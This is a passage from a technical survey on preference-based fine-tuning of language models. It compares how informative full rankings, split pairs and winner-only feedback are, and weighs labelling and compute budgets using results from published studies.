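A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, or 1, 6 and 28 for K = 2, 4 and 8. Many of these preferences are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The 28 pairs in a list of eight have about 268 million possible combinations of winners, but only 8! = 40,320 form a consistent order. A ranking therefore carries at most log₂(K!) bits, or 1, 4.6 and 15.3 bits for K = 2, 4 and 8.

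Even counting bits this way overstates what a developer learns about the rewards. When a judge picks at random between two equally good responses, the choice produces a full bit, but nearly all of it is noise. Fisher information is a better measure because it describes how precisely unknown quantities can be estimated from a set of answers. If one kind of answer has twice the Fisher information of another, a developer needs half as many for the same precision.

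Fisher information is easy to work out under the Plackett–Luce (PL) model when the responses are about equally good. Choosing the best of m such responses gives 1 − 1/m units of information about their rewards, so a pair gives half a unit. A full ranking is a series of these choices from a shrinking set, which makes it worth

$$2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)$$

separately judged pairs. For a list of eight this is 10.6, well short of 28.

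| Worth of one judgment, in separate pairs | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, fitted with the PL likelihood | 1 | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 1 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| Top two, ranked | 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Winner only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

### Full rankings against split pairs

The first two rows of the table correspond to PL-DPO and the all-pairs loss. Splitting a ranking into pairs, known as rank breaking, is convenient, but *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on reward learning for robots, notes that it keeps the data while discarding the ranking's joint structure.

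Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, warn that rank breaking can give inconsistent estimates in general, but show that it is sound under the PL model, where the chance that A ranks above B doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Each pair is therefore a correct observation by itself, and the only error is to treat the pairs as independent. If a judge mistakenly ranks the worst of eight responses first, the PL likelihood counts this as one very unlikely choice, while the all-pairs loss counts it as seven separate unlikely results.

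Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the two estimates mathematically. They assume that judges follow the PL model and that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known, fixed list of d features, such as the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, and the weights θ are unknown. The features have size at most L and the weights at most B. The dataset contains n ranked lists, which the learner cannot choose.

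Their error measure is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the estimated reward gap between two responses on a training list. If the data cover every direction in feature space, then with probability at least 1 − δ the errors are at most

$$\text{full ranking: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log\frac1\delta)}{\gamma_K^2\,n}}, \qquad \text{split pairs: } C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log\frac1\delta}{\gamma_2^2\,n}}$$

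where C is a constant, γ_K = e^(−4LB) and γ₂ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB)). Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so both estimates converge to the true reward. But going from K = 2 to K = 8 makes the first bound 16 times larger and leaves the second unchanged. Taken literally, longer lists never help and splitting them is better.

Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ comes from a loose analysis. For large n, they calculate the actual variance of each estimate, which is more informative than a bound on its error. The full-ranking estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which has the smallest possible variance in this limit. The pairwise estimate has a larger variance because it maximises a product of pair probabilities that is not the true likelihood. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 lists, the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error as the data grew, and its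 advantage was greater for lists of nine than for lists of four.

For responses of about equal quality, the variance formulas imply that splitting each ranking into pairs requires 6% more lists to reach the same precision at K = 4 and 13% more at K = 8. The increase approaches a third for very long lists. A difference this small would be hard to detect in a fine-tuning experiment, which may be why PL-DPO and the all-pairs loss performed about equally in the controlled tests.

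### Weighting the pairs

Much of the lost precision comes from giving every pair equal weight. In a list of eight, the first choice produces seven pairs and the last produces one, although the first choice is not seven times as informative. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) studied rank breaking on fixed datasets. The PL formulas above suggest a simple weight of 2/m for each pair, where m is the number of candidates still available when the judge picked the pair's winner.

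In the running example, the three pairs that A wins each get a weight of 0.5, B's two wins each get 0.67, and C's win over D gets 1. When all scores are equal, and only then, these weighted pairs push the four candidates exactly as PL-DPO does, which removes the loss of precision.

The 2/m rule gives C–D the largest weight of the six pairs because no other pair from the same choice repeats its information, while LambdaRank gives it the smallest. The 2/m rule suits a developer who wants accurate rewards for all four responses, and LambdaRank suits one who mainly cares which response comes first. So LiPO-λ, which uses LambdaRank's weights, could beat PL-DPO even if judges' rankings followed the PL model perfectly.

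### Naming a winner against ranking several

Suppose the judge only names the best response. Under the assumptions of the table, this is never worth as much as two separate pairs, no matter how long the list is. Saha and Gopalan proved a more general result of this kind. A learner has n items and repeatedly chooses k of them to show a judge, who follows the PL model. The learner must find an item that would beat the best one with a probability above ½ − ε, and must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of queries has to be at least of the order of

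$$\text{winner only: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta, \qquad \text{top } m \text{ ranked: } \frac{n}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

The first expression doesn't contain k, so showing eight items at a time is no better than showing two, apart from constant factors. Ranking the top m reduces the number of queries by a factor of m, and a full ranking reduces it by a factor of k. Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of both limits.

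A longer list compares more items at once, but the best item stands out less. If the best item beats any other 55% of the time, it leads by 10 percentage points in a pair. Against seven equally good rivals, it wins 14.9% of the time and each rival wins 12.2%, a lead of only 2.7 points. The two effects cancel in one algorithm, which keeps a current champion and compares it with k − 1 new items at a time. Covering n items takes only about n/k groups, but the number of times the judge must see each group grows roughly in proportion to k. If the judge ranks the top m items instead of picking only the best, that number falls by a factor of m.

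*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same limit on winner-only feedback when the goal is to rank all n items rather than find a single good one.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) extends the comparison beyond the PL model. The judge still adds independent noise to each item's true quality, but the noise can follow any log-concave distribution, such as the normal or logistic. The learner must order every pair correctly unless the two items differ in quality by less than ε. With full rankings of all k items, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with k. With winner-only feedback, the main obstacle is the item least likely to win. If seven responses are equally good and the eighth has a reward 4 lower, the eighth wins about once in 380 judgments under the PL model. A few full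 rankings make its low position clear, but winner-only feedback can't easily separate it from an even worse response.

An experiment with simulated control tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm learned from answers to 25 questions about driving a car or landing a spacecraft. It did as well when each answer ranked three options as when each answer gave only the best of five.

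These results are based on the number of questions asked, and a question that asks for a full ranking takes more work to answer. They still suggest that a judge who has already read all eight responses should report more than just the favourite.

### Choosing which responses to rank

A developer who can choose the candidates can also make each ranking more informative. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, use a standard statistical method, D-optimal design, to decide which K of N items a person should rank. Let z be the difference between two items' features. The design chooses how often to show each set S so as to maximise

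$$\log\det \sum_{S}\pi(S)\sum_{(j,k)\in S} z_{jk}z_{jk}^{\top}$$

where π(S) is the share of questions that show S. The determinant grows when the feature differences are large and point in many directions, which is what the learner needs to estimate all of θ. Two near-duplicate responses have a z close to zero, so comparing them adds almost nothing.

The inner sum treats all the pairs in a set as independent. This does little harm, because the true information in a ranking of equally good responses is proportional to the same sum, so the design still favours the right sets.

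The practical difficulty is the number of sets, since 100 items can form about 3.9 million sets of four and 186 billion sets of eight. Thekumparampil and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves the design by adding one set at a time, and they search a random sample for the next set instead of checking every possible one.

Their bound on the squared error contains K⁴, so it also gets worse as lists grow. Yet they report that larger K reduced the number of rankings needed in their experiments, so the bound evidently doesn't reflect the benefit of longer lists.

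Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, set out to close this gap. They list three earlier guarantees for ranked feedback, including the one from Zhu and colleagues, all of which deteriorate as K increases. In their own setting, a new prompt arrives in each of T rounds, and the learner chooses up to K candidate answers for a judge to rank. The reward is again linear with d features, and judges follow the PL model. The aim is to reduce the average reward lost by giving the answer the learner believes is best instead of the one that really is. If every round uses K candidates, the loss is at most of the order of

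$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{K\,T}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Moving from two candidates to eight halves this bound, or achieves the same bound in a quarter of the rounds. The proof also removes an exponential dependence on the size of the rewards from the main term, which most earlier bounds contain.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of d/(K√T). The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, so they don't settle whether longer lists could help more. The Fisher information suggests that they don't, because each of the K − 1 choices in a ranking can add only a limited amount of information. In that case, the value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, as in Saha and Gopalan's results, and not to the number of pairs.

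The result depends on how the learner picks the responses to rank. The learner starts with the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, then adds responses as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall, so it may stop before reaching K. The guarantee does not cover the usual practice in alignment, where a developer samples eight responses from a model and ranks them all.

Lee and colleagues also report that their algorithm worked better with split pairs than with the PL loss, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. But Zhu and colleagues fitted each estimate to the complete dataset, while Lee and colleagues made small updates to theirs after each observation. For a list of eight, that means 28 updates with split pairs and eight with the PL loss. Lee and colleagues' two versions also use different rules to choose the candidates, so the loss is not the only difference between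 them. The advantage of the full likelihood holds for fully fitted estimates on large datasets, and does not necessarily carry over to an online algorithm.

### Where the assumptions break down

All of these results assume that a judge is as reliable with eight responses as with two, which is probably not true of people. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant for this reason, citing advice to ask people to compare no more than seven options. Information falls with the square of the noise. If the noise doubles, a response whose reward is 1 higher wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, and a ranking of eight is worth 2.6 separate pairs instead of 10.6. An increase in noise of only about two-thirds makes a ranking of eight no more informative than a ranking of four at the original noise level.

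Fatigue doesn't affect a reward model, but its mistakes still aren't independent. If it overrates long answers, it will do so on every list, so more rankings will give a more precise estimate of its bias without correcting it.

The PL model may also be wrong, and then the full likelihood can do worse than split pairs. In the earlier example of a duplicated answer, fitting the PL model to full rankings put the majority's support at 67% instead of 60%. The all-pairs loss correctly gives 60%, because each version of the majority's answer beats the alternative in exactly 60% of the rankings. Alovisetti and colleagues also split full rankings into pairs, and their method needs only an upper limit on the variance of the noise, not its exact distribution. For a developer who doubts the PL model, that robustness may justify collecting 13% more lists.

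Accurate reward estimates don't guarantee a good policy, even in the linear setting. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset. This happens because an answer that seldom appears in the data can get a high estimate by chance. A pessimistic version of the method avoids the problem by lowering the estimates for answers that the data cover poorly. They suggest that the penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near its starting point plays a similar role.

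Theory and practice differ most in how they treat the policy. Zhu and colleagues fix the features and fit only the weights on top of them. DPO and its listwise variants update the whole network, so the features change during training. Training also often stops after one or a few passes over the data, before the loss reaches its minimum. The direction and size of the early updates may then matter more than the variance of the final estimate. Those updates differ considerably between PL-DPO and the all-pairs loss, and none of these theorems covers them.

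## With a fixed labelling budget, is it better to add prompts or responses?

The statistical results count rankings, but a developer pays for judges' time, and ranking eight responses takes longer than choosing between two. A simple model of the time needed for one prompt is

$$T(K) = t_{\text{prompt}} + K\,t_{\text{response}} + m_K\,t_{\text{compare}}$$

The judge reads the prompt once, reads K responses, and makes m_K comparisons to sort them. With an efficient sorting method, m_K is at most 1 for two responses, 5 for four, and 16 for eight.

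*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives average text lengths for several preference datasets. In OpenAI's summarization data, the prompt (a post to summarize) has 336 tokens and each response (a summary) has 35. In WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the prompt has 48 tokens and each response has 189. Suppose a judge reads five tokens a second (about 225 words a minute) and spends 10 seconds on each comparison. A post then takes 67 seconds to read and a summary takes 7, while a WebGPT question takes 10 seconds and an answer takes 38.

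| Task | K | Seconds per prompt | Prompts in 100 hours | Worth in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 91 | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Summaries | 4 | 145 | 2,480 | 9,500 |
| Summaries | 8 | 283 | 1,270 | 13,400 |
| Long answers | 2 | 96 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Long answers | 4 | 212 | 1,700 | 6,500 |
| Long answers | 8 | 474 | 760 | 8,000 |

A pair takes about the same time in both tasks, but longer lists take much less time for summaries because most of the work is reading the post. The last column is the number of prompts multiplied by the Fisher information in each ranking, assuming that judges are as reliable with eight responses as with two. For long answers, lists of eight would lose their advantage over lists of four if judgments on them were only 11% noisier, while lists of four would keep their advantage over pairs until judgments on them were 32% noisier.

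Under this model, asking only for the best response is rarely worthwhile. Finding the best of four long answers, instead of ranking them all, takes three comparisons rather than five. That saves 20 of 212 seconds but lowers the judgment's value from 3.8 pairs to 1.5.

Longer lists are most attractive when most of the labelling budget goes on something other than reading responses. In the dataset from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the preferred answer themselves in 91% of pairs. Its 2,243 prompts have an average of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses each. Once an expert has written a good answer, rejecting one more model response takes little longer than reading it.

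None of this measures the value of having more varied questions. In 100 hours, judges could rank eight long answers to each of 760 questions or compare two answers to each of 3,750 questions, and the larger set of questions will cover more topics.

### InstructGPT's lists and Llama 2's pairs

OpenAI and Meta made opposite choices. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt so that it could collect comparisons faster (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

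Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model. *Llama 2* gives prompt diversity as the main reason for using pairs and leaves other schemes to future work. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way, which may not be many more than InstructGPT had, but they came from far more prompts. Writing a prompt adds to the fixed time spent on each list, so longer lists would have taken less labelling time per comparison. Meta accepted the extra time in exchange for more diverse prompts.

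Neither company reported a test of the alternative. Both were training reward models, so their choices don't directly show what is best for DPO or a listwise loss.

InstructGPT's researchers found that pairs from the same prompt can't be treated as separate examples. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a list of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass over the data could use it for eight updates. When they instead put all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element and averaged their losses, the overfitting stopped and accuracy on held-out comparisons was much better. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Without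 it, a list of nine would have six times the weight of a list of four.

Meta got more out of each pair by also asking annotators whether the winner was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that included "unsure"). It then trained the reward model with a loss that required a larger margin for clearer wins. These ratings capture some of the information about quality gaps that a plain choice omits, without requiring annotators to read a third response.

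### Do people stay reliable as lists get longer?

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group who produced none. There are no separate published rates for lists of four responses and lists of nine. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), on an earlier OpenAI project, reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in similar ways, and identifies pairs of similar outputs as especially ambiguous.

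Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators less often when the two responses were closer in quality. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the agreement rate was 80.7% when one response was significantly better, 60.9% when one was slightly better, and 54.7% when the annotator saw almost no difference. Human annotators also agreed with each other more often when the responses were clearly different.

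Longer lists contain more neighbouring responses of similar quality. If response quality follows a bell curve, two random responses differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations. Neighbours in a ranked list of four differ by an average of 0.69, and neighbours in a list of eight by only 0.41. A judge sorting eight responses therefore spends much of the time comparing responses that are hard to tell apart. The resulting mistakes should mostly be swaps of nearly equal responses, which did little harm in the experiments with corrupted rankings.

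This argument covers only the difficulty of the comparisons, not fatigue or the effort of remembering eight long answers. Direct measurements of how time and agreement change with list length are hard to find, so the reliability assumption in the cost table is largely untested.

A budget can also pay for several people to judge the same responses. OpenAI mostly used one contractor per comparison to save money. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, make independent errors and find every pair equally hard, each is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time, but the three could each judge a different prompt for the same money.

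### A direct test with a fixed number of responses

Song and colleagues tested this trade-off in their 2024 study of data diversity. They fixed the budget at 2N responses and divided them among N prompts with two responses each, 2N/3 prompts with three, or N/2 prompts with four. They trained LLaMA-7B and OPT-1.3B with PRO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the top response. They scored each trained model by its average reward from a separate reward model.

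| Prompts × responses | LLaMA-7B, PRO | LLaMA-7B, SFT | OPT-1.3B, PRO | OPT-1.3B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 55.16 | 54.63 | 53.78 | 52.63 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 55.89 | 55.53 | 54.67 | 54.18 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 57.50 | 56.13 | 55.30 | 55.06 |
| 3,000 × 2 | 53.31 | 53.80 | 50.13 | 50.47 |
| 2,000 × 3 | 53.00 | 53.74 | 50.76 | 51.26 |
| 1,500 × 4 | 55.25 | 55.05 | 52.28 | 51.93 |

Four responses per prompt did better than two in every column at both budgets. GPT-4 also compared the answers of LLaMA models trained on the three kinds of dataset, judging each pair in both orders. In each comparison between two models, the one trained on longer lists won more often than it lost.

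Much of the benefit of adding responses, and perhaps most of it, comes from having a better answer to imitate rather than from the rankings. At the larger budget, going from two responses to four raised LLaMA's score by 2.34 points with PRO and by 1.50 with SFT. For OPT, SFT gained more than PRO, 2.43 points against 1.52. A developer who only needs a good answer therefore doesn't have to pay for a full ranking.

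The result is harder to generalize because the extra responses came from different models. The original data contained two responses per prompt, and Song and colleagues added one each from two other language models, Curie and Alpaca. A list from several models is likely to be more varied than the same number of samples from one model, which is why Haldar and colleagues mixed models of different strengths. A developer who samples two more responses from the same policy may gain less.

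A reward model reordered all the responses, so the experiment doesn't account for the extra difficulty people might have ranking four at once. Another OpenAssistant reward model then scored the results, and the two models may share biases. The GPT-4 comparison partly addresses this concern.

The budget counts every response as one unit, so a list of four always costs twice as much as a pair. This is reasonable for the data used. Anthropic's helpful dialogues average 163 tokens of context and 88 tokens per response, according to *Llama 2*. With the reading speed and comparison time assumed earlier, labelling a pair takes 78 seconds and labelling a list of four takes 153, almost double. For answers as long as WebGPT's, the ratio would be 2.2, and the money for 24,000 pairs would buy about 10,900 lists of four instead of 12,000.

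Noise is a more serious problem, because LLaMA had only one training run per setting. With four responses per prompt, increasing the number of prompts from 12,000 to 16,000 lowered its PRO score from 57.50 to 56.42, although the larger dataset contained the smaller one, so random variation can probably shift a score by about a point. The 0.73-point gain from two responses to three is within that range, and at the smaller budget the same change lowered the score slightly. The gains from two responses to four are more convincing because they recur in all eight comparisons, including those for OPT, which had three runs per setting.

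### Evidence in favour of more prompts

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, provide a second test, using DPO. They sampled N responses per prompt from a Mistral-7B model, labelled them all with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. As N grew, they used fewer prompts to keep the total number of labels the same. The table shows win rates against the starting model according to two other reward models, Eurus and PairRM.

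| Prompts and labelled responses | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, 2 random | 57.1 / 55.5 | 61.5 / 60.7 | 68.3 / 67.5 |
| Half the prompts, 4 | 58.2 / 56.6 | 62.1 / 59.7 | 69.4 / 67.7 |
| A quarter of the prompts, 8 | 58.0 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 60.5 | 64.2 / 64.5 |
| 1/64 of the prompts, 128 | 52.9 / 50.2 | | |
| All prompts, 2 selected (AEPO) | 60.3 / 57.0 | 62.1 / 59.5 | 71.6 / 68.8 |

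Using four responses per prompt on half the prompts was about as good as using two on all of them, and usually slightly better. Using eight on a quarter of the prompts worked for helpfulness but lowered the win rate on harmlessness by three or four points. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a few excellent examples can teach a model to be helpful, but that learning to avoid harm takes a wide range of examples. Using 128 responses per prompt left too few prompts, and the model barely improved.

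This test probably understates the value of longer lists, because DPO used only one pair from each list. With eight responses, it discarded six of the eight labels, whereas a listwise loss would have used them all. On the other hand, Jinnai and Honda, like Song and colleagues, assume that labelling cost grows in proportion to the number of responses. They point out that this assumption favours long lists, because people find it harder to rank more options.

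*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open chat models, gives stronger evidence for adding prompts. DPO improved as the dataset gained new prompts. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000 while keeping the same UltraFeedback prompts slightly lowered scores on DROP (reading), GSM8K (mathematics) and AlpacaEval. Almost every prompt in the final dataset has only one pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found about 6,000 duplicated prompts in that dataset, and removing the repeats left nearly 265,000 pairs.

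The experiment with repeated prompts isn't quite a test of longer lists, because ordinary DPO treats each pair as a separate example. The largest set has about six pairs per prompt, which is every possible pair among UltraFeedback's four responses, so each response can appear in three updates. The slight decline could be the same kind of overfitting that InstructGPT's researchers fixed by training on each prompt's pairs together. A fairer comparison would train on the four responses as a list.

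Even so, the Tülu results fit with those of Song and colleagues if the value of a new prompt depends on what it adds to the existing ones. Song and colleagues took all their prompts from one collection of dialogues. With two responses per prompt, doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000 raised LLaMA's PRO score by only 0.6 points, whereas doubling the responses raised it by 3.0. They blame similar or duplicate content for the shrinking returns, and found that performance rises linearly with a measure of prompt diversity based on short sequences of words. Tülu 3 had to perform well on reading, mathematics, following precise instructions and much else, and more answers to a history question won't teach a model to follow an instruction such as a word limit.

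The choice of prompts matters as well as the number. For Tülu 3, adding almost 20,000 prompts written around specific constraints significantly improved scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Adding a different set of about 26,000 prompts raised IFEval scores by only one point and slightly lowered the average across all tests.

Together, the experiments suggest first labelling enough prompts to cover the intended uses, then increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to about four. The case for labelling eight responses per prompt is weaker when each additional response means fewer prompts.

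### Choosing which responses to label

A developer can sample many responses and pay people to judge only a few. The last row of the table above shows the results of annotation-efficient preference optimization (AEPO), Jinnai and Honda's method for doing this. AEPO samples 128 responses to every prompt and selects the two that maximise

$$m(y_1) + m(y_2) - \lambda\,u(y_1, y_2)$$

Here u is the similarity in meaning between two responses, computed by a small language model, and m(y) is a response's average similarity to the whole sample. A high m is a rough sign of quality, assuming that content shared by most samples is usually sound. The last term penalises pairs that are too similar. A judge then compares only the two selected responses.

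Suppose two near-duplicate answers each have m = 0.8 and their similarity is 0.95. The pair scores 1.6 if λ = 0 and 0.65 if λ = 1. A typical answer with m = 0.8 and a reasonable alternative with m = 0.7, whose similarity is 0.6, together score 1.5 if λ = 0 and 0.9 if λ = 1. AEPO therefore tends to select two versions of the same answer when λ = 0. Its win rate on AlpacaFarm, measured with Eurus, was 55.3% with λ = 0, which was lower than with random pairs, and 60.3% with λ = 1.

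AEPO beat random pairs on AlpacaFarm and harmlessness with the same number of labels. On helpfulness, it improved results under one reward model but not the other. Labelling all 128 responses for every prompt, which takes 64 times as many labels, raised the Eurus win rate on AlpacaFarm to 67.3%, so selection gives only part of the gain available from more labels. On harmlessness, AEPO came within a point of labelling all 128.

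*TaP* (2025) applies a similar idea to responses from 65 models. Comparing every pair would take 2,080 judgments per prompt. The method groups the responses into five clusters by meaning and keeps one from each, which leaves 10 pairs. It always keeps GPT-4's response, so that every list has at least one good answer.

### Choosing prompts and pairs together

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, let the model being trained determine which pairs to label. For each candidate pair, they compute the gradient of DPO's score s for both responses, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to raise each score. They call the difference between these gradients φ and choose the pair with the largest value of

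$$\sqrt{\varphi^{\top} V^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad V = \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \varphi\varphi^{\top}$$

This value is large when a pair would change the model in directions that the pairs already labelled don't cover. D-optimal design chooses lists by the same principle, but uses fixed features instead of a language model's gradients. Two pairs from the same prompt often have similar gradients, and then labelling one lowers the value of the other. The rule can therefore select either a new prompt or another pair from an old one, without fixing K in advance.

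A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues use a small set of adapter weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same size, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selects 50 of the 3,000 pairs for labelling. The researchers train the model on the new labels with DPO before the next round.

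ActiveDPO reached higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods on summaries and long answers, although in at least one setting all the methods had nearly converged by the last round. One of the earlier methods did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, so a plausible rule for choosing data can waste labels. The evaluation is narrow because reward models, rather than people, judged the responses used for training and also scored the trained models, on 100 prompts per task.

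The best data also depended on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Gemma-2B on each of two datasets, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three preference datasets. One preference dataset gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. Labels that ActiveDPO selects for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Can a tenth of the prompts be enough?

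Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts by how much the model's responses to them differ in quality. They sample five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and compute

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac12\Big)^2$$

Each term measures how far the preference probability in a comparison is from 50%. Suppose half of a model's responses to a harmful request refuse and half comply, with a reward gap of 4 between the two kinds. When a refusal is compared with a harmful answer, the one with the higher reward is then preferred 98% of the time, and the preference variance is about 0.12. With a gap of 0.4, the variance would be about 0.005.

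Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. The theorem computes this variance from the policy's own scores, which are all 0 at the start of training, so the variance is 0 for every prompt. DPO still learns from labelled pairs at that point, so the theorem can't explain the first updates, but a simpler argument can. If a judge prefers the first response in a pair with probability q, the initial gradient on that pair, averaged over the judge's possible labels, is proportional to q − ½. Preference variance computed with a reward model is the average of (q − ½)² over the prompt's response pairs, provided the reward model predicts the judge well.

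Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half, across two models and two datasets. Selecting prompts by variance also beat the simpler rule of selecting them by the largest reward gap between any two responses, even when the reward model used for selection had only a billion parameters.

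The most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's existing labels, with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts by variance | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All prompts | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

The selected tenth beat the full set on all three measures, but by margins not much larger than sampling error. The experiment also lacks an essential control, training on a random tenth of the prompts, so the result may mainly show that about 6,000 prompts are enough for this kind of training. That would agree with Song and colleagues' finding that more prompts of the same kind add little.

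Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that GPT-4 produced them. Selecting the best tenth of 60,000 prompts also requires sampling and scoring 300,000 responses. This extra work is worthwhile if people provide the labels, but much less so if a model does.

The same measure could set the list size for each prompt. A third or fourth response adds little when the responses barely differ, but a longer list may be justified when their quality varies widely. The experiments on preference variance used one pair per prompt, so they don't test this.

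Some methods avoid human labels altogether. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu et al., 2024) labels a response with the log ratio of its probabilities under a well-aligned model and a weaker one. This has the same form as DPO's score s, but the two models need not be a policy and its reference. With a pair of Mistral-7B models and instructions tailored to each type of prompt, the method scored 82.6 on RewardBench. Labelling eight responses then requires only computation, and the number worth using depends on how much computation it takes to sample and train on them.

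## How many responses per prompt are worth sampling and training on?

When a reward model or a set of tests supplies the labels, longer lists take more computing time rather than more of annotators' time. A developer can then choose separately how many responses the policy samples, how many the reward model scores, and how many enter the loss. A common DPO recipe samples and scores five responses but trains on only the best and the worst. Listwise methods usually train on every response they sample.

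### What each response costs

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 400, and the reward model is as large as the policy. One unit of compute is a forward pass over one token, which is the arithmetic a model does to read or write it. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two units. Training on a token therefore takes about three units for the policy and one more for the reference policy, which needs only a forward pass.

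The policy processes the prompt once and generates K responses, so sampling takes 200 + 400K units of compute. The reward model processes the prompt again with each response, which takes 600K units. Training takes 2,400 units for each response in the loss.

| K | Sampling | Scoring one at a time | Scoring every pair | Training on one pair | Training on all K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
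| 4 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 8 | 3,400 | 4,800 | 28,000 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 16 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 120,000 | 4,800 | 38,400 |

As lists get longer, a judge that compares every pair, like the reward model in *LiPO*, soon takes more compute than any other step. At K = 8, it takes more than sampling the list and training on all of it combined. With a reward model that scores responses one at a time, a list of eight takes 13,000 units of compute if the developer trains on one pair and 27,400 if the developer trains on all eight responses.

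These figures count arithmetic operations, and running times differ. A model generates tokens one at a time but can process many at once in training, so a sampled token usually takes longer than a training token. If it takes five times as long, training on all eight responses adds 56% to the total for one pair instead of 111%. Extra passes over the data raise that percentage because they repeat the training but not the sampling or scoring.

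Memory can also limit the list size, since a listwise loss needs all K scores before any gradient can be computed. One workaround is to compute the scores first, then the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, and then run the backward passes one response at a time. The extra forward pass increases training compute by about a quarter.

### What a larger sample buys

If the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve, the best of K responses improves quickly at first and then slowly as K grows. The next table measures quality in standard deviations above the policy's average. Its third column assumes a reward model that ranks about 73% of pairs correctly, as *LiPO*'s did for summaries. With a bell curve, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 between reward and quality.

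| K | Best response, perfect scoring | Top-scored response, 73% accuracy | Total cost, one pair | Total cost, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 9,000 | 13,800 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 13,000 | 27,400 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 21,000 | 54,600 |

Going from two samples to four raises the quality of the best response by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.23 per extra sample, while going from eight to sixteen raises it by 0.34, or 0.04 per extra sample. A more accurate reward model can help as much as a longer list. Choosing from four responses with perfect scoring gives a better result than choosing from eight with a reward model that is 73% accurate.

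### When more samples make the model worse

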